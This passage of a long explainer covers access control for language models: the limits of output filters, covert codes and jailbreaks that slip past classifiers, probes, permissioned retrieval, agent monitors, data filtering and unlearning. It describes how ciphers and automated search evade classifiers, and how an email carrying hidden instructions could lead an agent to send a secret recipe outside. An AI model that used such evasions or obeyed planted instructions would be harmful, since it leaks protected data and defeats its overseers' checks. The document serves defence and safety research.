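Amer and colleagues also identify a case where a perfect check is possible. If software can see each action a program is about to take and block it, the software can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly, without predicting what the program will do. A sandbox for a coding agent works this way. This approach doesn't help if the forbidden action is showing Ben a text that reveals the recipe, because the software then has to judge whether the text reveals it.

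### What a private code would have to contain

Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem applies to answers of limited length. They assume that a forbidden text is still forbidden when written in code, if the reader can decode it. They also assume that the model can apply any code the user chooses, and that the filter sees only the answer and doesn't know the code. Under these assumptions, the company has to permit every answer or none.

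Suppose the company permits "Your order has shipped" and forbids "The bath is at 62 °C." Some code swaps these two sentences. If Ben and the model are using that code, "Your order has shipped" gives him the temperature, so the company should have forbidden that sentence too. The same argument applies to every other permitted sentence, so if the company forbids one text, it must forbid them all.

Ben can't design a code that turns the true recipe into one particular harmless sentence unless he already knows the recipe. The code would contain all of the recipe's 50 or so bits, so the model's answer would teach him nothing.

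Ben could instead fix a code in advance that gives every possible value of a setting its own harmless phrase. The code contains none of the secret, so he could learn something from the phrase the model chose. But he has to give the model the code, normally in the same conversation, and a classifier that reads the whole conversation may recognise it. Glukhov and colleagues say that their all-or-nothing result does not cover checks on the input and output together, or checks that use the model's internal state.

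They also describe how a user and a model could use standard cryptography to agree on a key that an observer can't work out. A classifier couldn't read the encrypted answer, but it could recognise that it was scrambled and block it. Ben therefore needs a code that makes both his instructions and the model's reply look ordinary, that the model can apply reliably, and that doesn't require him to know the answer. The theorem doesn't show that he can find one.

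### How much a disguise costs the attacker

Disguises can also make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. The model scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. They warned that the difference between the two attacks suggested attackers could find disguises that hurt performance less.

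Newer models lose much less when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. On all five sets of questions, jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. If the trend has continued, the stronger models released since lose even less.

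The loss also depended on the task. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning, and 12.0% on the test that mainly requires recall. The most capable models lost almost nothing on recall. That is bad for the dye company, because Process K is just five numbers that a model would have to recall. Someone who needs help with a long project might lose more. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average.

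Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each attack got past Anthropic's current classifier, using 25 harmful biology questions on each of three protected models.

| Type of attack | Questions that got past the classifier | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search (Boundary Point Jailbreaking) | 92–100% | under 5% |
| Best hand-written attack without a cipher | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
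| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |
| Most other attacks | near zero | varied |

The ciphers get the attacker past the classifier but lead to worse answers, which is the trade-off defenders hope for. The automated search largely avoids this trade-off. It leaves the question unchanged, so it can succeed even when the classifier can read the question. A classifier as capable as the main model might make the same kind of mistake. However, the search relies on repeated attempts, which gives the provider a chance to notice it.

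Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to base a safety argument on the assumption that jailbreaks make a model less capable. They studied one family of models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Even so, their results greatly weaken the practical reassurance the earlier figures seemed to offer.

### Letting the classifier use the model's own work

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards miss a lot of information because they don't have access to the model's activations. A linear probe reads those activations, which places it between a separate classifier and a model that judges its own answers. If the main model has to decode Ben's question before answering it, the decoded meaning may appear in the activations, where the probe can use it without being able to decode the question itself. The probe also falls outside the assumptions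 of Ball and colleagues, whose filters have no access to the model's internals.

Cunningham and colleagues found that about 1.4% of recorded attacks succeeded against a probe that read every layer of the model, and that probes reading fewer layers did worse.

The probe makes different mistakes from separate classifiers, but it still depends on the main model. If the company replaces that model, it needs a new probe, and if Carl retrains the model, the old probe could become unreliable. Someone who could build the model in the theorem of Ball and colleagues could presumably also train it so that the probe misses hidden requests. With a probe, the main model no longer makes the final decision, but the decision still relies on the model's activations, so the model stays in the trusted computing base.

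### Approving the answers in advance

The company could avoid judging new text by limiting the model to answers people have already checked. Glukhov and colleagues propose templates with blanks, such as "Order [number] will arrive on [date]." A language model chooses the template that best fits the request, and ordinary software can fill in the blanks. The list of templates is finite, so people can examine every one. If requests also have to come from a fixed list and the model always gives the same answer to each, the company could replace the model with a lookup table.

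This limits how much Ben can learn from each answer, even if he and the model share a code. With N approved answers, each answer he receives can carry at most log₂ N bits. If there are 64 approved answers, the limit is 6 bits, so he would need at least nine answers to get the 50 bits of Process K. If there are two, he would need at least 50. The blanks can undo this protection if the model fills them in. A blank that accepts any three-digit number can carry about 10 bits, enough for one complete setting.

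Allowing only answers from an approved list would make the model much less useful. Even if a 50-token answer had only two reasonable choices for each token, there would be about 10^15 versions to check. The company could approve a tiny fraction of them and block the rest, but Amer and colleagues point out that blocking harmless text can be dangerous, because it may withhold a warning. A plumber who asks whether the pipes from the blue bath could scald him needs an answer, and the people who wrote the list may not have thought of his question.

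Approved answers suit narrow jobs such as telling customers when their orders will arrive, where a few dozen templates may cover nearly everything. A model that does only that job doesn't need to know Process K.

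## Keeping restricted knowledge outside the shared model

If nobody trains the shared model on Process K, Ben can't get the recipe out of its weights, however he words his question. Ana still needs the recipe for her work, so the company's software has to give it to the model when she asks. An ordinary access check can control that step, much as the kernel controls access to a file.

### Retrieval with document permissions

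The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and puts them in the model's context. The company first splits its documents into passages. A small model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for passages with similar meanings. The software stores the vector with the passage and the access list of the original document. When a question arrives, the software does roughly this:

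```
user = the account that the login system has verified
allowed = passages whose access list includes user
found = the few passages in allowed that best match the question
answer = model(question, found)
```

*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) proposes that a company label every document with the roles that may read it, and that the search cover only documents open to the person asking.

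When Ana asks, "What bath temperature does Process K use?", the search finds the recipe, and the model reads 62 °C from its context. When Ben asks the same question, the second line excludes the recipe before his search begins. The model might get a sales brochure about the blue instead, and it can truthfully answer, without any refusal training, that it doesn't have the temperature.

Ben's vaguer question about "a blue that lasts" also stops being a problem. The access lists are attached to documents, so the system doesn't have to infer from his wording which object he wants. He also can't get around the lists by asking for a translation, a program or a hint.

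The check has to come before the model reads the text. If a company instead gave the model every matching passage and told it which ones Ben may know about, it would again be relying on the model to refuse. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that permission rules can hardly constrain a model's answer once the model has the text. It describes defences that also remove restricted details from individual passages. The plumber could then see the bath temperature on a page with the other four settings removed.

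This design can meet Anderson's requirements. Ben can't edit the access lists, the model has no other route to the recipe, and the check is a few lines of ordinary code that an engineer can analyse along with the search software. For Ben's requests, the model is outside the trusted computing base, like his text editor. Even if it followed every instruction he gave it, it couldn't reveal the recipe, because it never received it.

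Answers need access lists too, because people save and forward them. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) gives each answer the intersection of the permissions on the passages used to produce it. If Ana's answer draws on the recipe and on a confidential supply contract, only people who may read both documents may read the answer.

### When Ben's answers must stay the same

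Goguen and Meseguer defined a strict standard for this kind of separation in 1982. Under noninterference, nothing that one group of users does affects what another group can see. For Ben, the condition is

answer(q, R, S) = answer(q, R, S′)

for every question q. Here R is the set of documents he may read, and S and S′ are any two versions of the documents he may not read. Because models choose tokens partly at random, the comparison assumes the same random numbers both times.

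Suppose the company changes 62 °C to 75 °C in the recipe file. Noninterference requires that Ben's answers stay exactly the same. If the model guesses 62 °C from general knowledge of dyeing, that isn't a leak, because it would have made the same guess with 75 °C in the file.

This condition avoids the problem of defining when an answer "conveys" the recipe, which made refusals hard to verify. An engineer only has to show that the restricted documents never enter the calculation. If the model receives only q and passages from R, its answer can't depend on S, and the engineer can prove this without examining the model's weights. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) uses a similar argument for differential privacy, where the model can't leak more about the document store than the search results already did.

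A model trained on Process K fails the condition even if it refuses reliably, because a different recipe would have produced different weights. A retrieval system can also fail it if Ana and Ben share any component that handles restricted text.

Suppose the software saves answers to avoid computing them twice. Ana asks for the bath temperature, and ten minutes later Ben asks the same question and gets her saved answer. Model software also saves intermediate results for text it has already processed, and *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) lists stale copies of these among the threats its design must handle. The company needs to keep both kinds of cache separate for users with different permissions. Otherwise, even if Ben never sees a saved answer, he might learn from an unusually fast reply what someone else has been asking.

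Search indexes can leak in less obvious ways. If the software picks the five best matches from all documents and only then removes the ones Ben may not read, he can infer from a short list that restricted documents matched. Many search engines give rare words more weight, so if the engine counts words across all the company's documents, a new laboratory report can change the order of Ben's results. Other systems follow links from one document to another. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks permissions at every link, so that a search starting from a sales page can't end at the recipe.

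The stored vectors also need protection, because anyone who can read them can reconstruct most of each passage. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), early releases of several vector databases had no authentication.

An assistant with a shared memory might note during Ana's conversation that the blue bath runs at 62 °C, then use the note to answer Ben. To prevent this, the note should have the same access list as the recipe. A leak through fine-tuning is harder to repair. If Carl trains the shared model on last month's conversations, including Ana's, the recipe may end up in the weights, where the document check can no longer protect it.

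### One model for each level of access

Retrieval supplies facts well, but it may not teach a model a department's terminology or writing style. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) therefore looks at ways to train on restricted documents. The simplest is to train a separate model for each access level. Ben's model would learn only from documents he may read, so it would satisfy noninterference, but it would have much less training data.

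They measured this loss on 10,829 recipes for 10 kinds of dish and 22,742 reviews of 50 films, treating each kind of dish and each film as an access level. The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

Their own method, DOMBA, divides the access levels into two groups and trains a model on each. To choose the next token, it rescales the two models' probabilities and takes the lower one for each candidate, so a token is unlikely to be chosen unless both models give it a high probability. If only one model has learned Process K, the other's low probability will usually keep "62" out of the answer. For Ana, the company would also train the second model on the laboratory's documents, so that both models could produce the recipe.

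| Design | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, film reviews | Success at inferring secrets, recipes | Success at inferring secrets, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| One model per access level | 27.9 | 54.2 | not measured | not measured |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

In the last two columns, 0.5 means that an attacker can't distinguish real secrets (such as cast members' names) from false ones. DOMBA keeps most of the benefit of shared training and leaks much less than the ordinary model. However, it only limits leakage, because one of the two models answering Ben has still learned the recipe. It also requires running two models for every answer and ensuring that no secret appears in both groups.

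Segal and colleagues used a 2018 model with 117 million weights because it contained little information about the films and recipes before the experiments. A current model starts with far more general knowledge, so it might lose less from having separate versions.

### Modules that software can leave out

An arrangement that needs fewer computing resources keeps one shared model and puts restricted knowledge in adapters, which are small sets of added weights. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) train each adapter on one security domain, a group of records that require the same credentials, and keep the shared weights frozen. A system outside the model verifies the user, looks up the permitted domains and activates the matching adapters. The mechanism is correct if every answer comes only from those adapters and the shared weights.

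Ben's questions would run without the laboratory adapter. Ana needs the staff and laboratory adapters together, which is harder. Jayaraman and colleagues tried averaging the adapters' effects, merging their weights, and training a new adapter on the combined data. Averaging failed with more than two domains. Training on the combined data worked best, but a company with 10 domains could need up to 1,023 adapters to cover every combination.

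The first test of the separation measures the utility gap, which is the drop in quality on one domain's questions when the software activates the wrong adapters. For Llama-3.1-8B with two active domains on a set of factual questions, the gap in exact answers was 0.20 with averaging, 0.18 with merging and 0.59 with combined training. The second test measures how well an auditor can work out from the model's token probabilities which domains are active. On the same questions, a simple version of this test scored 0.95 to 0.97 for all three designs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

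High scores are good here because they show that the adapters behave differently, but an adapter could still contain something it shouldn't. If Carl accidentally included a memo with the bath temperature in the sales adapter's training data, that adapter would still do badly on almost all laboratory questions, and both scores would stay high. The guarantee depends on accurate records of which data went into which adapter.

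Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built larger modules for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. The design is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several parallel blocks of weights (experts) and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

y = sum over the chosen experts i of gᵢ(x) · Mᵢ(x)

where x represents the token, Mᵢ is an expert and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. Each data owner trains an expert alongside a frozen copy of the public model, which teaches the separately trained experts to work together. To exclude an owner's data, the operator removes that expert and its entry in the router before the calculation begins.

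Adding seven experts to the public model raised its average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

They also tried to extract training documents from the mathematics expert. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents, sampled ten continuations, and counted a document as extracted if any continuation nearly matched the original. They extracted 1.6% of the documents from a model trained directly on the mathematics data and 0.7% from the combined model. The rate was still 0.1% for a public model that was not trained on the data, because some openings have only one likely continuation. An active module can therefore leak training documents to anyone allowed to use it.

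An optional last step also leaves a small gap in the separation. It tunes the whole router on public documents that resemble each owner's private data, as chosen by a classifier trained on that data. A trace of that choice could remain in the router after the operator removes the owner's expert. The trace would probably reveal very little, but strict noninterference would require skipping the step, and skipping it lowered the average score to 51.3.

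In these designs, software chooses the modules before the model starts. Wybitul's untried design would instead let the model activate a module when it needs the knowledge inside. If Ben asked about a restricted topic, outside software would detect the activation, look up his credentials and stop the answer. He might find wording that kept the module inactive, but then the model would lack the knowledge to answer him. The design would remove the gap in ability between a model and a weaker classifier, as long as the knowledge is only in the module.

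Two designs from 2026 come close to this idea. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trains a small module for each category of data, and the operator switches off the modules a user isn't authorised to use. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, trusted software sets an authorisation value of 0 or 1 that nothing in the prompt can change. When the value is 0, no private expert runs. A missing or malformed value also counts as 0, which is a fail-safe default. The paper treats blocking the private experts and confining the effects of private training to them as separate claims. Switching off a module protects Process K only if both claims hold.

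### A monitor for agents, and what its refusals reveal

An agent chooses its own actions, so the company can't rely only on a permission check in a fixed search step. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a program between an agent and its tools that approves or blocks every tool call.

ARM aims to meet all three of Anderson's requirements. It mediates every call because it is the agent's only connection to the tools. The agent can't tamper with it because it runs as a separate process with fixed permissions, and its log reveals later changes. Its roughly 910 lines of Python apply fixed rules without consulting a language model, so people can analyse and test it. Chinaei acknowledges that mediation is complete only if the operator routes every call through the monitor.

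The monitor tracks where information came from, so data from an untrusted email stays untrusted after another tool summarises it. It also tracks blocked calls, because a denial can itself reveal information.

Suppose the laboratory names its test folders by bath temperature. An agent working for Ben tries to open "blue-60", "blue-61" and "blue-62". The system returns "not found", "not found" and "permission denied", so Ben learns the temperature without opening a file. This violates noninterference, because a different recipe would have produced different error messages. The company could return "not found" in every case, but then an honest employee wouldn't know to ask for access.

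Chinaei considers an attack in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads. The instructions make the agent try a forbidden action, then send out what the denial revealed. ARM links each denial to the agent's next call and blocks that call too. It stopped this attack and two others that hide where data came from, while a simpler tracker missed all three. Each decision took less than a millisecond.

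These tests show that the mechanism can work, but Chinaei built each of the three scenarios to require a feature that the simpler tracker lacked. The tests did not measure false alarms, which could be a serious problem. As published, the rule blocks any call that follows a denial. Each block also counts as a denial, so one mistyped file name could stall an agent completely. An attacker who waits before using the information might also get past the rule.

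ARM monitors only the calls that pass through it, so a coding agent can bypass it by writing a script that accesses files directly. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole agent in a virtual machine and checks every file and network operation that crosses the machine's boundary, whether it comes from a tool call or a script.

### When an authorised session leaks

Ana is allowed to read the recipe, so the document check correctly allows it into her assistant's context. Suppose she then asks the assistant to summarise an email from a supplier, and the email contains hidden instructions to send the recipe to an outside address. Every read was permitted, but the assistant could still use Ana's authority to send the recipe to a competitor. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

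KAIROS can hold a doubtful action while the agent continues, then decide whether to allow it once the consequences are clearer. On a standard set of attacks, it cut the attacks' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and agents completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as with no defence. However, a language model decided whether to allow the doubtful actions. When Hempel and colleagues used fixed rules alone, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but agents completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks.

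*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) explains why noninterference is too strict for many agents. An assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its owner is free, so its messages depend on private data by design. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one could also be made to leak.

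Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if the monitor withdraws every tool that hidden instructions could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that the agent fixed its plan beforehand and that each hidden instruction triggers a single call. Under this rule, Ana's assistant could summarise the email safely but couldn't send a reply. The proof covers only what an attacker can learn from the content and order of messages, so an attacker who can time the replies may learn more.

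### Secrets without a reliable label

All these designs depend on correct access lists. Suppose 40 passages mention the bath temperature, and each has an independent 5% chance of carrying a list that wrongly includes Ben. The chance that he can read at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The software would then give him the temperature even if it followed every list correctly. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports that some retrieval defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong.

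Inferring the label from the question is not a reliable substitute, because people may not name the project. Ben, for example, could ask about "the blue". The same survey describes a company confidentiality filter that caught only 74.35% of the cases it should have when people left out the project's name.

Even perfect labels would not protect hazardous expertise, because its sources are mostly public and withholding one textbook from Ben would achieve very little.

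Separable modules face a similar problem. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge from general abilities without making the model worse. That seems too pessimistic for Process K, since a model can be excellent at chemistry without knowing one company's recipe. The objection is stronger for virology, because even if a developer puts the most specialised material in a module, the shared model may be able to work out some of it from the biology it still knows.

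## Removing the knowledge from the model

The safeguards so far all protect knowledge that part of the system can still supply. If that knowledge is removed, the company no longer has to decide whether to release it when Ben asks about Process K, so he can't exploit a mistake in that decision.

The company can leave out the files that contain Process K, but nobody has a list of the files that contain hazardous expertise. A developer can try to find and remove the relevant text before training, remove the knowledge afterwards, or make the model store it in weights that the developer then deletes.

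### Filtering the training data

Data filtering means leaving restricted material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* describes a filter for text related to biological threats. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. Ordinary software then searched the training data for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two. This step cleared about 92% of the documents and took very little compute. The rest could then go through a small classifier to determine which to drop. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped everything the search had flagged.

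Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology. The public version of this test was a poor measure of knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that scored each possible answer separately, so the model could not compare the options. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

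The filtered models were also hard to retrain on the missing knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breakers, the method that disrupts a model's activations on forbidden requests. If Carl retrained a filtered model for the sales team, he would be unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

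A determined attacker could train for longer. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. Good training text may be harder to get, because the specialist documents and test questions together cost more than $200,000 to produce.

The researchers also tried training on specialist documents that a model had rewritten with errors, much as the company might plant a decoy recipe with a bath at 70 °C. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology helped them guess.

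### Hiding a few words instead of a whole document

Suppose a company memo reads, "The blue sells well in Italy and comes out of a bath at 62 °C." A document filter has to keep the whole memo or drop it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied filters that work on individual tokens, which could hide the temperature and keep the sales news. The training loss becomes

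L = −[m₁ log p(y₁ | x) + m₂ log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

where m is 0 for a restricted token and 1 for any other. The model still reads "62 °C" but gets no training in predicting it. A stricter version also replaces the restricted tokens with a blank marker, so the model never reads them.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained filtered models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, an unfiltered model would need about a 7,000th of the filtered model's computing with the stricter token filter, and about a 30th with a document filter. Both filters worked better as the models grew.

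These models were still smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a lot from the few examples the filter misses. For the company, if 40 passages mention the bath temperature and the filter catches 95% of them, two remain. A larger model might memorise a number it had seen only twice, even if a small one did not.

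### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap that general ability filled

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot tried removal on a far larger model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the class of models with 3 trillion weights. That is more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance* have. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so it could not rely on a separate classifier to block requests. Instead, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data.

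*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing hacking knowledge from the model lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the new model still gained 48 points. The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the model would otherwise have had.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The removal therefore probably affected only this later stage and left in place whatever the base had learned about attacks. The later training may also have made the model better at using that knowledge.

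General programming ability probably explains much of the rest. To repair a program, a model has to work out how the program behaves on unexpected input, and an attacker needs the same skill to find a weakness. Moonshot could remove descriptions of attacks, but it could not remove the ability to reason about faulty code without making the model a worse programmer. The refusals are unlikely to stop attackers from using that ability, since FAR.AI got past nearly all of them.

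The results from *Deep Ignorance* look much better partly because its tests mostly measured factual knowledge. Process K is also a set of facts, so I expect filtering to protect the recipe well but to be less reliable against a skill a model can build from permitted material.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering comes too late if the company has already trained its model on the recipe. Training again from the beginning is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make an existing model lose particular knowledge. One simple method, gradient difference, uses the loss

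L = −L_restricted + α · L_ordinary

The minus sign reverses normal training on the restricted text, so the model gets worse at predicting it. The second term keeps the model good at everything else, and α sets the balance between the two. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on restricted text in a random direction while keeping its activations on ordinary text roughly unchanged.

After either treatment, the model may stop answering questions about Process K. But refusal training can also achieve that without removing anything. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, therefore define removal by what remains in the weights. Let Y be the true answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process. The information is gone if

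I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the recipe had said 75 °C instead of 62 °C, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. This is close to noninterference, but applied to the weights instead of to Ben's answers.

Nobody can directly calculate whether a large model's weights still contain the knowledge, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. Suppose the company tries to unlearn 50 unrelated recipes. A tester retrains the model on 40 of them, then asks about the other 10. The 40 recipes contain no clues to the other 10, so if the model now answers correctly, those 10 must still have been in its weights.

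Deeb and Roger did this with 785 facts at a time, retraining on four-fifths and testing on the rest. They used an 8-billion-weight Llama model and three collections of facts from its original training, including the years of historical events. For every unlearning method they tried, the retrained model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy it would have had without unlearning. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses. On four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, which is 31% of the original accuracy if the original scored 80%. Even so, 88% recovery means that most of the information had stayed in the weights.

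Removal worked better for facts that the model had learned more recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays and then tried to remove them. With two of the three removal methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, not far above guessing. So the company might have more success removing Process K if Carl had added it in a recent round of fine-tuning, though the experiment tested only one collection of facts.

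Some methods called unlearning do not change the model's weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of 13 unlearning methods in AI agents, includes methods that alter the model's input, its written reasoning or its activations while it runs. These may hide the answer without removing the knowledge. In security terms, each is another guard, and anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

### Copying the behaviour into a new model

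Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that even when a model behaves as if it never had some knowledge, its weights can retain something that helps it relearn that knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost the same. When they then taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

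They repeated the imitation with a new model that started from random weights, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never been trained on it. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The company could unlearn Process K as well as possible, then distil the result into a new model. The new model would copy the old one's behaviour without access to the knowledge hidden in the old one's weights.

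Starting from random weights is expensive. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore tried damaging the old weights and using distillation to repair them:

new starting weights = (1 − α) · old weights + α · β · random noise

At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and at α = 1 only noise remains. β sets the size of the noise. More damage made the restricted ability harder to bring back, but the model took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much compute. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

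Those models had about 100 million weights. In a test on a model with 2 billion weights, using questions about biological and cyber threats, the method still slowed relearning, but the model's score on general knowledge fell by nearly 5%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues think they did too little repair, because they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data.

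### Confining the knowledge and then deleting it

Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can use different components to produce the same fact, which makes it hard to cut the fact out later. A developer can instead influence where the model stores it in the first place. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, reserves some weights for restricted knowledge and steers the training updates from restricted text towards them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe an improved version called selective gradient masking. In outline:

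```
for each piece of training text:
    if labelled restricted:
        run the whole model
        update only the reserved weights
    else if labelled ordinary:
        run the model with the reserved weights set to 0
        update only the other weights
    else:
        run and update the whole model
after training, set the reserved weights to 0 permanently
```

Training on ordinary text trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them does little damage. The older version of the method blocked the training signal as it passed back through the model's activations, which disturbed the updates to other weights and still let some restricted knowledge into them. The new version calculates all the updates normally, then discards those that would write restricted knowledge outside the reserved weights.

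The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in dyeing recipes, an unlabelled memo about Process K also changes mainly those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 64 million weights, trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the restricted knowledge. They left about 144 million tokens, 20% of the Spanish, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

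In a more realistic test, they trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. They then fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biological text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
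| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Selective gradient masking matched the strict filter while still letting the model learn from articles on medicine and chemistry. It reduced training efficiency on general subjects by about 5% to 6%. The largest of these models is tiny by commercial standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. The results therefore show that the mechanism works, but not that it would remove a dangerous ability from a leading model.

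### What a model can do without the knowledge

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the fact appears in its context. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was in the context. Circuit breakers made it harder to get answers this way, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

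This hardly matters for Process K. Ben can't paste in the recipe because he doesn't have it, and if he did, he wouldn't need the model. But for hazardous expertise, an agent with a search tool can fetch the sources. The researchers reply that someone with the same search tool could read the sources directly, so the model would add little. This only partly reassures me, because some people would still need the model to explain them.

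The model may also infer what the filter removed. If the company deletes the recipe but trains on its purchasing records, "18 kg of salt for each 1,000-litre batch" still reveals one of the five settings. Filtering has to cover documents that imply the secret as well as those that state it. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in those pages.

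Removing knowledge from a model removes it for every user, so Ana loses the recipe along with Ben. Wybitul criticises unlearning for this reason. The company can give the recipe back to Ana through retrieval, with an access check on the file. It could also keep two versions of the model, one with the knowledge and one without. Selective gradient masking produces both from one training run, because the developer can save a copy before deleting the weights reserved for that knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could instead train the missing material back into a filtered model for approved users, which would take much less compute than starting again.

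Honest users also lose some permitted knowledge. Shilov and colleagues note that on a strict setting, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Hiding individual tokens is more precise, though it still slightly lowered biology scores in Rathi and Radford's work.

A model may also answer a question without indicating that it lacks the relevant knowledge. When asked about dry lips, one of the paper's filtered models replied that they could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. The company's plumber might likewise get a confident but invented temperature for the pipes and burn his hands.

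### Evidence that refusals need the knowledge

Developers could respond by training a filtered model to decline questions in the area it doesn't know. But a method called *Token Inoculation* is based on the opposite idea, that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it must withhold. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put a special token before the hazardous sentences in biology papers and continued training a model on those papers. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 hazardous questions, with each answer placed after the token. For 500 of the same questions, they also trained it to refuse when the token was absent.

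The company running the model never supplies the token, so the model refuses by default. The token resembles the secret key in *SudoLM*, except that no user receives it. Typing the token into a question did not help an attacker, because the model had learned to respond to it only at the start of its own answer.

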